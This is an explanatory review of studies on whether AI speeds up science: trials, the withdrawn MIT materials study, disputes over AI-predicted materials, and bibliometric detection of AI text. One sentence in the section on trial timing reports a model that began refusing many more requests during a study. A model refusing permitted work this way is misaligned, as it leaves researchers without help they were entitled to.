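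This design is easier on participants, since nobody has to work without AI. But it measures the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI. Researchers could multiply these gains over several generations of models, but only if the task stayed suitable for all of them. Like Anthropic's benchmark of speeding up a training program, the task may also overstate the gain in everyday research.

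From June 12 to July 1, 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Fable 5, so they had to use weaker models. The best of these scored 10.8 points lower on a standard coding benchmark. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) uses the interruption for a difference-in-differences analysis of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. It compares the share of pull requests that projects accepted from Fable 5 users with the share from developers who had never used the model. The study found no sign that the stronger model got more work done.

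That doesn't necessarily contradict METR's 1.8. METR held the task fixed, but in everyday work developers can use a better model to attempt harder changes. Projects might accept the same share of those. Acceptance rates are also a weak measure of speed or value. The two groups of developers had chosen their own models, so the comparison is valid only if their acceptance rates would otherwise have moved in parallel.

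### AI feedback on 31,020 preprints

The largest of these experiments is *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took preprints posted on arXiv between January and June 2024 and used AI to write feedback on a random half of them. They emailed those papers' authors a private link to the feedback, which contained a review, suggestions for other titles and a grammar check. They did not contact the other papers' authors.

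The experiment began with 34,340 papers in 150 fields. The researchers left out the 9.7% whose authors had posted a new version before the emails went out, since the feedback could not have caused those revisions. That left 31,020 papers, and the two halves were still similar in the characteristics the researchers checked.

Over the next month, authors who received feedback posted 12.55% more revisions than the comparison group, or about 4.5 per 100 papers instead of about 4. Across the 15,542 papers that received feedback, that is fewer than 80 extra revisions. The result passes the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, but Kelly and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect.

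These are effects of being sent feedback, which many authors may never have opened. If authors read the feedback on one paper in four, the earlier formula would put the effect at 0.02 revisions per paper whose authors read it. But the formula assumes that the email has no effect on authors who ignore the feedback, which this experiment can't confirm. The email alone may remind an author to upload a corrected version they had already written.

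A placebo would help here, such as a similar email without specific comments. Wang and colleagues decided against one because authors might dismiss it as spam. They point out that authors who received feedback also used more AI in their later writing, which suggests that they engaged with the feedback. Among authors who had shown little sign of using AI before, the estimated share of AI-written text in later abstracts was 15.0% with feedback and 14.2% without. But an email that advertises what AI can do might increase AI use even if its comments were useless. A generic checklist for revising papers might have been a better placebo, since it would have given authors a reason to read the email.

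Even if the comments caused every extra revision, the number of revisions doesn't measure progress, because repairing a proof and fixing a misspelt name can each count as one revision. Revising also takes time that the author could have spent on new research. Wang and colleagues compared the texts and found hardly any difference in surface edits between the groups, but some signs of more substantive changes among authors who got feedback. This is encouraging, but they describe the analysis as exploratory, and it doesn't show that the papers became more correct or more useful.

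The effect was statistically significant among authors with shorter careers, authors with fewer well-cited papers, and papers with no contacted author from an English-speaking country. In these groups, revisions rose by 19% to 20%. The effect was not significant among more established authors or papers with a contacted author from an English-speaking country. The researchers conclude that AI feedback may help most where people have less access to criticism from colleagues. That is plausible, but an effect can be significant in one group and not in another even when the true effects are similar.

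Counting serious errors would be more informative than counting revisions. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) describes a trial run of a Google tool that gave authors feedback at two computer science conferences in 2026. Among participants with theory papers, 35.4% reported finding gaps that took more than an hour to fix. This is much closer to a measure of better research, but it is self-reported. There was also no comparison group, and some participants might have found the same gaps without AI.

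### Checking social science results

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) assigned AI to teams. At seven events in 2024, 288 researchers formed 103 teams and spent up to seven hours checking papers from leading social science journals. The teams tried to reproduce selected results by running the original authors' code on the original data, then looked for errors in the code and proposed extra checks.

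Teams were randomly assigned to work without AI, to use ChatGPT however they liked, or to be AI-led. Members of the AI-led teams had to do everything through ChatGPT and were not allowed to read the paper, the data or the code themselves.

| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
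| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

The gap between 94% and 91% is negligible, because two teams failed without AI and three failed with its assistance. This part of the experiment could hardly have shown a benefit anyway, because the organizers had chosen results they could reproduce themselves with small adjustments. AI assistance didn't make the teams significantly faster either. In interviews some months later, members of AI-assisted teams nevertheless said AI had sped up their work, so here too people perceived a benefit that didn't show up in the measured times.

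Major errors are those that could affect a paper's claims, such as a mistake in defining a key variable. Teams without AI found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Both kinds of team included people who could read the code, so the result suggests that AI assistance changed how carefully they read it or what they spent their time on. AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

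The 37% figure is the most likely to be out of date. The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the AI-led ones struggled with made-up reasoning, long debugging loops and more material than the model could take in at once. Brodeur and colleagues call their result a lower bound on what AI could do. By August 2026, OpenAI's coding agents were completing many tasks that take a person hours, although people still often had to step in. But Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on the everyday work of Epoch AI, a research institute, and none met the standard the institute expects of an employee. An AI-led team would probably be far better today at running someone else's code, but it is less clear how much better it would be at noticing that a variable measures the wrong thing.

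Better models won't necessarily fix the AI-assisted teams' problem with major errors if the cause is that people read less carefully. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* cites a 2026 experiment in which 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, they completed more than twice as much of the task, but their typical score on technical questions about the code they had produced fell from 100% to 87.5%. For a researcher, the loss of understanding can outweigh the extra output if the code contains an error that only someone who understands it would notice.

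### Beginners in a biology laboratory

The experiments described so far all involved work at a computer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps with work done by hand. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of standard laboratory tasks without instruction. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI chatbots of mid-2025.

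Three of the tasks made up the main workflow. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. Too few people finished for this to be good evidence that AI makes no difference. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 for a statistically significant result, which is more than two and a half times the internet group's completion rate.

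Partial progress gives more information. The AI group got further on average, and a larger share of it reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In one task, it succeeded about six days sooner. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the main comparison, which they had planned in advance. Even so, a modest benefit fits the data better than no benefit.

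Over the weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. A video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text.

The trial provides little evidence about how much AI speeds up professional biologists, who already know how to do such work and might use AI for quite different things. But its results fit the idea that laboratory work is a bottleneck. Although the chatbots of 2025 did well on written biology tests, they gave their users only a small advantage in the lab.

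### Models change faster than trials report

Brodeur and colleagues held their last event in November 2024, and their manuscript is dated March 2026. The paper on the laboratory trial appeared about six months after the last session. These delays are short for academic publishing, but AI models can change a great deal in that time.

In an extreme example, Anthropic measured in August 2025 how much AI helped people program a robot dog. It gave the job to two teams of employees with no background in robotics. The team with Claude Opus 4.1 did better than the team without AI, but the model could not do the tasks alone. Ten months later, people were no longer needed for this work. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working without human help, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on the tasks that people had completed.

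Models can also change in the middle of a trial. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed noticed that a model with the same name had begun to refuse many more requests while the team was still preparing its study. If everyone gets the new version at the same time, the comparison between groups can still be fair, but the result no longer measures the effect of a single model. The experts therefore want AI companies to keep fixed versions available throughout a study. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to record the exact version and the prompts, because nobody can interpret or repeat a trial without knowing what the participants used.

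The comparison group changes too. People get better at using AI, and tools that once counted as AI become ordinary features of a search engine or a text editor. Participants can also cheat easily, because anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas people in the comparison group of a drug trial usually can't get the drug. The laboratory trial gave participants special laptops that blocked AI in the internet group, but 4 of that group's 76 members still admitted to using some. Researchers also can't hide from participants whether they have AI, so part of any effect may come from what people expect it to do.

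Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model within hours, but a trial needs new participants. The experts suggest building shared collections of tasks, so that each team doesn't have to design its own. They also suggest testing the tasks on AI agents first, to find badly designed ones before paying people to do them. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed set of about 50 tasks that engineers would repeat with every new model, at a cost of roughly $10,000 each time. Experts would estimate how long each task takes without AI, so nobody would have to do it that way.

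That would be fast and cheap enough to keep up with new models, but it would again rely on people's estimates. The developers in METR's study were fairly good at judging which tasks would take longer, so the estimates might be good enough to track changes from one model to the next. The absolute speedup would be less certain, and experimenters could check it by having a few people do a random sample of the tasks without AI.

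Other methods are faster but give up random assignment. METR assessed Anthropic in eleven weeks, using data on models that were then current or not yet released. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's estimate of about 2 for the change in the pace of improvement could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A randomised trial shows cause and effect more clearly, but often for a model that researchers have stopped using.

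## The withdrawn study of AI in materials science

In May 2025, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research in the best-known study of AI in an industrial laboratory, whose author had been a doctoral student in economics at MIT. Neither the study's figures nor its withdrawal is evidence about whether AI helps materials scientists. Forecasts and policy reports had already used the figures, and the case shows how little outsiders can check when a study uses a company's confidential data.

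### What the paper reported

In *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, Toner-Rodgers (2024) described an experiment with 1,018 scientists in the research laboratory of an unnamed large US company. By his account, the company introduced an AI tool that generated recipes for new materials intended to have the properties scientists specified. The scientists then chose which materials to make and test. The company supposedly assigned 221 teams at random to receive the tool in three waves, about six months apart, starting in May 2022. This would have let him compare teams that had the tool with teams still waiting for it.

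He reported that scientists with AI discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product prototypes from new materials. The bottom third of scientists hardly benefited, while the top tenth discovered 81% more, supposedly because they were better at judging which of the tool's suggestions to test. He also reported that the tool automated 57% of the work of generating ideas, and that 82% of scientists were less satisfied with their jobs.

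### Why people believed it

A random rollout would have ruled out the usual selection effects. The study also seemed much larger than other experiments of this kind, such as METR's first trial, which had 16 developers. It appeared to follow four years of research, from the first idea for a compound to a prototype, while most experiments measure single tasks.

The results looked plausible too. The gain shrank from 44% for materials to 17% for prototypes, as you would expect if product development were a bottleneck. Toner-Rodgers had also anticipated many of the questions an economist would ask. He reported that the new materials were better and more original than the old ones, that teams weren't simply racing each other to the same discoveries, and that a gain of 13% to 15% remained after he counted the costs.

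The paper's findings contradicted the views of the two prominent MIT economists who had encouraged its author. Dugan and Lahart report in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* (2025), their investigation for The Wall Street Journal, that David Autor thought AI could help less specialized workers catch up with experts, while Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, doubted that it would do much for productivity.

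Even so, Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic" and Autor said he was "floored", according to The BS Detector's *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!* (2025), a blog post by a writer trained in materials science. In November 2024, Toner-Rodgers presented the paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research seminar, and a witness cited it in testimony to Congress. *Nature* and *The Atlantic* covered it. He stated on his website that the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, a top economics journal, had invited him to revise and resubmit it.

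Forecasters also used the study. *A widely shared AI productivity paper was retracted* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the careers organization 80,000 Hours cited it when arguing that AI could match humans in every area by 2030. The physicist who wrote the post works on computational materials science and had also taken the findings at face value.

### The withdrawal

On January 5, 2025, Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, emailed Acemoglu and Autor with questions about the paper's "academic integrity". Elkan told Dugan and Lahart that the tool sounded too good to be true for its supposed date, and that a company with such valuable software should have been boasting about it. The two professors looked into the matter and took it to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February.

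On January 31, the glass and ceramics company Corning complained to the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, about the web address corningresearch.com. The agency found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered it. He never responded, and Corning won control of the address. The owner of such an address can send emails that seem to come from the company, but Dugan and Lahart do not report that anyone did.

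Because the review was confidential, the paper kept gaining readers. Toner-Rodgers presented it at a Materials Research Society workshop on March 5. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists publications by the Congressional Research Service and the European Central Bank, from March 27 and April 1, among those that cited it.

On May 16, MIT published its conclusions in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025). The statement includes a letter in which MIT's Committee on Discipline told arXiv that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" or in the truth of the research. The committee understood that only authors can ask arXiv to withdraw a paper, but Toner-Rodgers had not done so when told to, so it asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT also contacted the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. Acemoglu and Autor said that they had brought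 their concerns to MIT and that nobody should rely on the findings in academic or public discussion.

arXiv then removed the paper. An editor's note to The Atlantic's *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode about the study, quotes its reasons as concerns about the data and "incomplete Institutional Review Board requirements". An institutional review board is the committee that approves research on people. Removal from one site did not clear the paper from others: the economics index IDEAS kept the abstract by Toner-Rodgers, complete with a suggested citation.

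MIT did not disclose the outcome of the review, citing student privacy laws and its own policy. It described its request to arXiv as a way to limit the effects of "misconduct", but did not specify the misconduct, so its statement leaves open whether Toner-Rodgers invented the data, altered real data or used real data without permission. MIT also did not identify the company or say whether the experiment took place. It did not name Toner-Rodgers, saying only that the author is no longer at MIT. Dugan and Lahart went further, writing that he appeared to have invented the entire study, and The BS Detector called the work entirely fraudulent.

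Toner-Rodgers did not respond to The Atlantic or to Dugan and Lahart, but they report that he gave other students an account in a WhatsApp message in May 2025. He said he had worked with real data from a large materials company, but admitted faking a data-use agreement after the company wanted to pull out. If that is true, the experiment may have happened, but nobody else can check what he did with the data. Corning and 3M, the only US materials companies Elkan knew of with so many scientists, told the journalists that they had not run the experiment or shared data with him.

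### The technical doubts

Some doubts concern whether the experiment could have taken place. The BS Detector could think of only 3M, DuPont, Dow and Corning as companies that might employ so many people to discover materials. None fitted well, because Toner-Rodgers described a laboratory that divided its scientists fairly evenly between metals, biomaterials, polymers, and ceramics and glasses. If no such laboratory exists, none of the results can be real. But outsiders may not know how a company organizes its research, and an author might disguise some details to protect a company's identity.

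The physicist on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted the tool itself. The physicist said that, as far as they knew, nobody would use the same AI tool to design both polymers and glasses, and that computer models of glass were nowhere near good enough for a study like this. If so, the company could not have tested the tool that Toner-Rodgers described. Toner-Rodgers did write that the tool was a set of models, which its developers adjusted for each application, and this partly answers the first objection but not the second.

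Other doubts affect only some of the results. To measure originality, Toner-Rodgers compared the atomic structures of new crystals with those of more than 150,000 known ones. The BS Detector objected that a single scale makes no sense for such different kinds of material without adjustments, which he never described. If right, this objection undermines the claim about originality but not the 44% figure. The blog also wrote that the spread of his scores looked "eerily similar" to a graph in a drug study he had cited. The similarity would be more serious if someone had copied the pattern instead of measuring it, but two graphs can look alike by chance.

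The measure of quality has a problem that any reader can check. Each material had target values for properties such as how strongly it bends light, and the formula was

quality = 1 / average of [(measured value − target)² / standard deviation]

The BS Detector pointed out that companies often care more about durability, cost and ease of manufacture, which are hard to reduce to one number. The formula as printed also fails when a target has no upper limit. Toner-Rodgers set such targets to infinity, which makes the distance from the target infinite and the material's quality zero, however good the material is. He may have used a sound calculation and described it carelessly.

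Some of the statistics are inconsistent too. In one version of the main result, the estimated effect is 0.195 and its standard error, a measure of the uncertainty due to chance, is 0.105. Toner-Rodgers marked this as significant at the 1% level. But the effect is 1.86 times its standard error, which is too small to be significant even at the 5% level by the usual calculation. This could be a typing error, and by itself it is little evidence of where the data came from.

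Even with genuine data, the study's design would not have let Toner-Rodgers estimate his headline effects by directly comparing teams with AI to teams without it. With three waves six months apart, every team would have had the tool by about the middle of 2023, and he took those effects from the last five months of data, which ended in June 2024. He would have had to rely on earlier months and on assumptions about how the effect develops over time.

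The BS Detector also describes the clear improvement in almost every measure as suspicious. Real trials of complicated work usually give messier results. But a large effect in a large trial could produce the same pattern, so it justifies a closer look without proving fraud.

Dugan and Lahart found changes between drafts that readers of the final paper could not have seen. The number of teams fell from 421 in April 2024 to 221 in September, and AI's share of idea generation fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%. Researchers can revise such figures for good reasons, such as when they change the definition of a team. Someone with access to the original records could have checked whether that had happened here.

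### What a reader can check

Companies often have good reasons to keep data private, and readers who ignored every study of confidential data would lose much of the evidence on how AI affects research. A reader can still ask where the data came from, whether someone at the company confirms it, who else has seen the data, and what the researchers planned in advance.

| Check | What it can establish | What readers of this paper had |
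|---|---|---|
| Provenance | Who collected the data, when and why | A description of an unnamed company's records |
| Named contact | Whether the company ran the experiment and agreed to share the data | Thanks to unnamed scientists |
| Data access | Whether the results follow from the original records | Summary tables and graphs |
| Preregistration | Whether the researchers chose their outcomes before seeing the results | An ethics approval number for the survey |

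A contact at the company is useful only if the person checking finds that contact independently. An editor should call the company's main number instead of writing to an address the author supplies, since anyone can register a convincing web address. The company could stay anonymous in print if the editor or the author's supervisor had confirmed its role and was willing to say so publicly.

Access to the raw data gives the strongest protection against invented data. Toner-Rodgers described 1.6 million entries in which scientists logged their daily work. Inventing that many consistent entries is much harder than inventing a table of averages, so an independent analyst who asked for the original files would have had a good chance of noticing a problem. Dugan and Lahart report that MIT's economists have discussed examining the raw data behind students' papers.

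With preregistration, researchers file their plan in a public registry before they see the results, and the registry records later changes. For example, on December 20, 2024, researchers in an unrelated trial added the name of their ethics board, the approval date and the approval number to their entry on the Social Science Registry (2024). Readers can see each field before and after the change and can ask the board to confirm the approval. Toner-Rodgers also printed an approval number, which gives no protection unless someone checks it.

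Preregistration can't show that an experiment took place, because people can register trials they never run. It would also have come too late for the rollout Toner-Rodgers described, which supposedly began before he arrived at MIT. He could still have registered his analysis plan before receiving the data.

Even a partial check helps. For example, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic can't see the redacted evidence, but they know which company it covers and that outsiders examined the company's internal data.

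### What counts as a new material

Even with reliable data, "44% more materials" would be hard to compare with other results, because researchers disagree about what counts as a new material. Toner-Rodgers counted a material as discovered when the company added it to an internal database of compounds fit for use in products. Others count a material much earlier, when a computer predicts that the compound could exist.

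Google DeepMind presented 2.2 million crystal structures predicted by its AI system GNoME as discoveries. In April 2024, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri published an analysis of them. The Stack's *Scant evidence Google's AI chemistry claims were misleading* reports that they found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. They also objected to the word "materials" for compounds with no demonstrated use. They saw potential in AI, but wanted more involvement from experts in making compounds and working out their structures.

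The 2.2 million figure is a count of predictions, so it can't be compared with a count of compounds that chemists have made, let alone with the number that a company could use in a product. Lack of evidence doesn't prove that the predictions are wrong, and some may turn out to be useful.

Researchers can still dispute a discovery after the compound has been made. 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI* describes A-Lab, a separate project at Berkeley in which a robot made compounds from predicted structures without human help. The project reported 43 new compounds, and Google promoted the work, although it had not run the experiment. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that doubts emerged within days of publication. Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues then reviewed all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new.

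They criticised how A-Lab identified what it had made. An algorithm compared measurements of each sample with the pattern expected from the predicted compound, and the critics found many of the matches too poor to confirm the compound's structure or purity. Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied that the critics' analysis had not been peer reviewed and contained multiple errors. Palgrave also doubted Toner-Rodgers's paper early on, mostly because it is hard to define when a material is new.

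The measured gain can depend heavily on how output is defined. Suppose AI lets a laboratory consider 50,000 candidate compounds a year instead of 1,000, but the laboratory has equipment to make only 200 of them. Because AI helps it choose better candidates, 28 of those 200 are useful instead of 20. Output is then 50 times as high if measured by candidates, unchanged if measured by compounds made, and 1.4 times as high if measured by useful materials. Only the last measure could indicate faster progress, and only if the extra eight materials are worth about as much as the other 20.

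## Counting papers and citations

Experiments follow dozens or hundreds of people for a few weeks. *Bibliometrics*, the measurement of research through publications and citations, can cover millions of researchers over decades because databases already list their papers. The drawback is that these researchers were not randomly assigned to use AI.

In most bibliometric studies of AI, researchers download the titles, abstracts, authors and dates of a large set of papers. They decide which authors used AI and match each one with a non-user who had a similar record before the AI user adopted it. Then they compare the output of the two groups using difference-in-differences.

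Identifying who used AI is the hardest part, because authors rarely disclose it. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on 7,251 medical journal articles and flagged 195. Only six of the 195 disclosed any use of AI in the writing.

### Finding AI in the words

After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, words such as "intricate", "pivotal" and "showcasing" suddenly became much more common in computer science abstracts, where they had been rare for more than a decade. In *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues use such shifts to estimate the share of sentences in an archive that a language model has substantially written or rewritten.

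They start with paragraphs that people wrote before ChatGPT. A language model reduces each paragraph to an outline and then writes it out again, which gives a human version and an AI version with nearly the same content. The researchers count how often each word appears in each kind of sentence. With a single word, the estimate would be

share of AI sentences = (rate in new papers − human rate) / (AI rate − human rate)

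Suppose a word appears in 1% of human sentences and 5% of AI sentences. If it appears in 2% of all sentences in this month's papers, AI probably wrote about a quarter of all those sentences. The actual method uses the whole vocabulary and picks the share of AI sentences that makes the observed words most likely.

By September 2024, the estimate was 22.5% for computer science abstracts on arXiv, 18.0% for electrical engineering and 7.7% for mathematics. The method also gave about 2.5% for computer science and mathematics in November 2022, when hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT, so false positives probably account for a few percentage points of each figure.

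Accurately estimating the share of AI-written text in an archive is much easier than telling whether one author used AI, because many people write "pivotal" without AI and an abstract has only a few sentences. Comparing users with non-users requires labeling individual authors, and the labels miss many users. When Liang and colleagues had a language model merely proofread a set of abstracts, the estimated AI share rose by only about one percentage point. Detectors also miss people who rewrite the AI's text, use AI only for code or data analysis, or have learned to delete the telltale words. In the medical sample, the detector missed nine of the 15 articles that disclosed AI use.

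AI users whom a detector misses end up in the comparison group, which can hide part of the effect. Suppose AI raises every user's output by 40%, but half of the supposed non-users are users too. Output in the comparison group then rises by 20%, and the estimated effect is only 17% more papers (1.4 / 1.2). Co-authored papers also create the opposite problem, because a detector can't identify which author used AI and may label all of them as users.

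### AI methods in six natural sciences

The largest study, *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), examines AI as a research method rather than as a writing aid. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Nature* published a revised version in 2026. The revised version covers 41.3 million papers since 1980 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It leaves out computer science and mathematics, where researchers publish most of the work on developing AI itself.

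The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognize from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They gave it papers from eight AI journals and conferences as examples and a random 1% of the remaining papers as counterexamples. They then used the trained model to find more AI venues and trained it again on papers from those. The model's F1 score was 0.875 on 1,320 papers that experts labelled by hand. This score combines the share of flagged papers that use AI with the share of AI papers that the model flags, and 1 is perfect. The model wrongly flagged one geoscience paper about "deep" uncertainty because it associated the word "deep" with deep learning.

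"AI" here includes many older techniques. The most common methods in flagged papers from before 2015 include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. A scientist who sorted data with a simple classifier in 1995 counts as an AI user. The count also misses scientists who draft every paper with ChatGPT but don't mention it.

The AI users published 3.02 times as many papers a year as other scientists and received 4.84 times as many citations. That is about 1.6 times as many citations per paper, so much of the citation gap exists because these scientists publish more.

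The ratio of papers is not very stable. In the 2024 version, which used a larger set of 67.9 million papers, AI users published only 1.67 times as many papers as others. The ratio nearly doubled after the selection of papers changed between versions, so it should not be read as a precise measure of AI's effect.

Hao and colleagues write that they cannot fully identify a causal link, and the ratio could be large even if AI had no effect. They count anyone who has published a paper that used AI as an AI scientist, and people who publish more have more chances to do so. In a hypothetical field, half the scientists publish 5 papers in a career and the other half publish 50. Each paper has a 2% chance of using AI, and AI doesn't change anyone's output. About 10% of the less productive scientists would ever publish an AI paper, compared with 64% of the more productive ones. The AI scientists would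 average 44 papers and the others 18, a ratio of about 2.5. Large, well-funded laboratories may also be both more productive and quicker to try new methods.

### Topic range and citations

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a language model trained on scientific papers to turn each paper into a list of 768 numbers, which works like a position on a map. Papers on similar topics get nearby positions. From each field they drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, found the average position of each set, and measured

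knowledge extent = distance from the average position to the farthest paper

Across 1,000 repetitions, the extent of the AI papers was 4.63% smaller on average, and it was smaller in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. The figure in the 2024 version was 4.96%, so this result barely changed between versions, although the ratio of papers did change.

The 4.63% is a difference in spread between two sets of papers. It doesn't mean that scientists now study 4.63% fewer topics, or that science has narrowed by that much over time. The measure depends on the most distant paper in each sample. Papers that share a method also share some vocabulary, which may make their topics look closer than they are. Science as a whole would narrow only if AI papers replaced more varied work that scientists would otherwise have done. That could well be happening, since time and funding are limited, but this comparison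 can't show whether it is.

A related measure is how often papers that cite the same earlier paper also cite each other. Ten citing papers form 45 pairs, so if a citation links nine of those pairs, the score is 20%. The score was 22% lower for AI papers than for others. Hao and colleagues describe crowds of researchers working around the same popular results without paying much attention to one another.

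*When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based papers concentrate on fewer topics and receive more citations, but journals retracted them more often. Some of the extra retractions may reflect closer scrutiny of widely read papers. Still, the higher retraction rate makes it hard to treat citations as a measure of quality. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that AI papers were more likely than others to be among the most novel in how they combined existing ideas, but slightly less likely to introduce a new phrase. Whether AI papers look more original therefore depends on how researchers measure originality.

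A paper from 2026 will need years to collect most of its citations, so citation counts can't yet show whether the latest AI models have led to better research.

### Language models and preprints

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI as a writing aid. They collected about 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 from arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). They left out core AI subfields, where the number of papers was growing quickly anyway, and looked for AI-written text in the abstracts.

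The study counted an author as an AI adopter from the first paper whose abstract scored above a threshold for AI text. It then used an *event study*, which lines up everyone's records around such a date and compares the months before with the months after. It also compared adopters with similar authors who had not adopted. Suppose adopters go from 0.20 papers a month to 0.30, while the comparison group goes from 0.20 to 0.22. The adopters' output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and the others' by 1.1, so the estimated effect is 1.5 / 1.1, or about 36% more papers.

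The estimated increases were 36.2% on arXiv, 52.9% on bioRxiv and 59.8% on SSRN. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive. For authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, it was 24% to 46%. This is consistent with AI mainly helping people who find it hard to write in English.

The adoption date is the weak point, because authors can count as adopters only in a month when they post a paper. A researcher might post nothing for most of a year and then finish several projects in quick succession. If the detector flags one of those papers, the quiet months fall before "adoption" and some of the productive ones after it, even if AI made no difference. Months with more papers are also more likely to include a flagged one.

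Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the adoption date may depend on productivity. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, reports that other researchers tested the method with placebo adoption dates and still found a rise in output after "adoption". The published percentages are therefore probably too high, though the pattern across language groups is some evidence that the true effect isn't zero. The percentages also don't show that AI sped up social science more than physics, because the archives differ in who posts there, how much of the work is writing and how easily a detector recognizes AI text.

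### Published articles in social and behavioural science

Anyone with a plausible manuscript can post a preprint, so *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2026) counts peer-reviewed articles instead. It follows 107,418 researchers in economics, psychology and other social sciences from 2019 to 2025, using the Scopus database.

The researchers began with 65 words that earlier studies had linked to AI text and kept the 12 whose use had at least tripled between 2021 and 2025. They counted an author as an AI-assisted writer if these words made up a larger share of the author's titles and abstracts after 2022 than before. They matched each of the 53,709 AI-assisted writers with an author who had published equally often before ChatGPT and was similar in field, career length, journals and other respects.

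The AI-assisted writers published 19% more than their matches in 2023, 42% more in 2024 and 72% more in 2025. With other definitions of an AI-assisted writer, the 2025 figure ranged from 52% to 88%. Researchers in the sample averaged 0.64 articles in 2022, so a 72% increase is roughly one extra article every two years.

Average journal prestige rose by only about 1%. The best journal in which an author published in a given year was 5% more prestigious than before, and the worst was 3% less prestigious. Some of this widening comes from publishing more papers, because the best of four papers will usually do better than the best of two. After the researchers adjusted for the number of papers, the gain for the best journal was 2.8% and the loss for the worst was no longer statistically significant. The number of articles in the top 5% of journals rose by 81%, slightly more than the number in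 other journals, so the extra articles don't seem to be mostly weak ones in minor journals.

This study avoids individual adoption dates by comparing everyone before and after the same event, the release of ChatGPT. But the number of articles an author publishes may still affect whether they count as an AI-assisted writer. An author who never used any of the 12 words before 2023 is labelled a user as soon as one appears. If one abstract in five contains such a word by chance, an author with one new article has a 20% chance of getting the label and an author with five has a 67% chance. People whose output grew for other reasons are therefore more likely to be counted as users, and matching on earlier output doesn't prevent this. Because the words were most common in 2025, the bias could also explain some of the year-to-year growth in the estimate. The alternative definitions don't rule out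 this bias, because they also rely on what authors published after 2022.

Comparing researchers who use AI with those who don't can also overstate acceleration, because leading journals publish a limited number of articles. Suppose two equally productive groups each publish 50 articles a year in a set of journals with 100 places. One group starts using AI and gets 63 places, leaving 37 for the other. The group using AI now publishes 70% more than the other, which helps its members' careers, but the field publishes only as much as before.

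### The total number of papers

Researchers can avoid both the detector and the competition problem by counting all papers. In *Does GenAI Rewrite How We Write?*, Qi, Cao and colleagues (2025) fitted a trend to the monthly number of preprints in four archives and allowed it to change when OpenAI released GPT-3 and ChatGPT. They concluded that language models had sped up submissions and revisions, and that fields that rely heavily on computing had benefited more.

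Contaldi searched arXiv's monthly totals for the dates that best fit a change in growth, and only then compared those dates with the history of AI. An AI agent collected the data, did the analysis and wrote the first draft under his direction. The growth rate first increased in mid-2022, some months before ChatGPT was released, and the increase came from the boom in AI research itself. Outside computer science, growth stayed close to its long-run rate, at about 8% a year, until late 2025.

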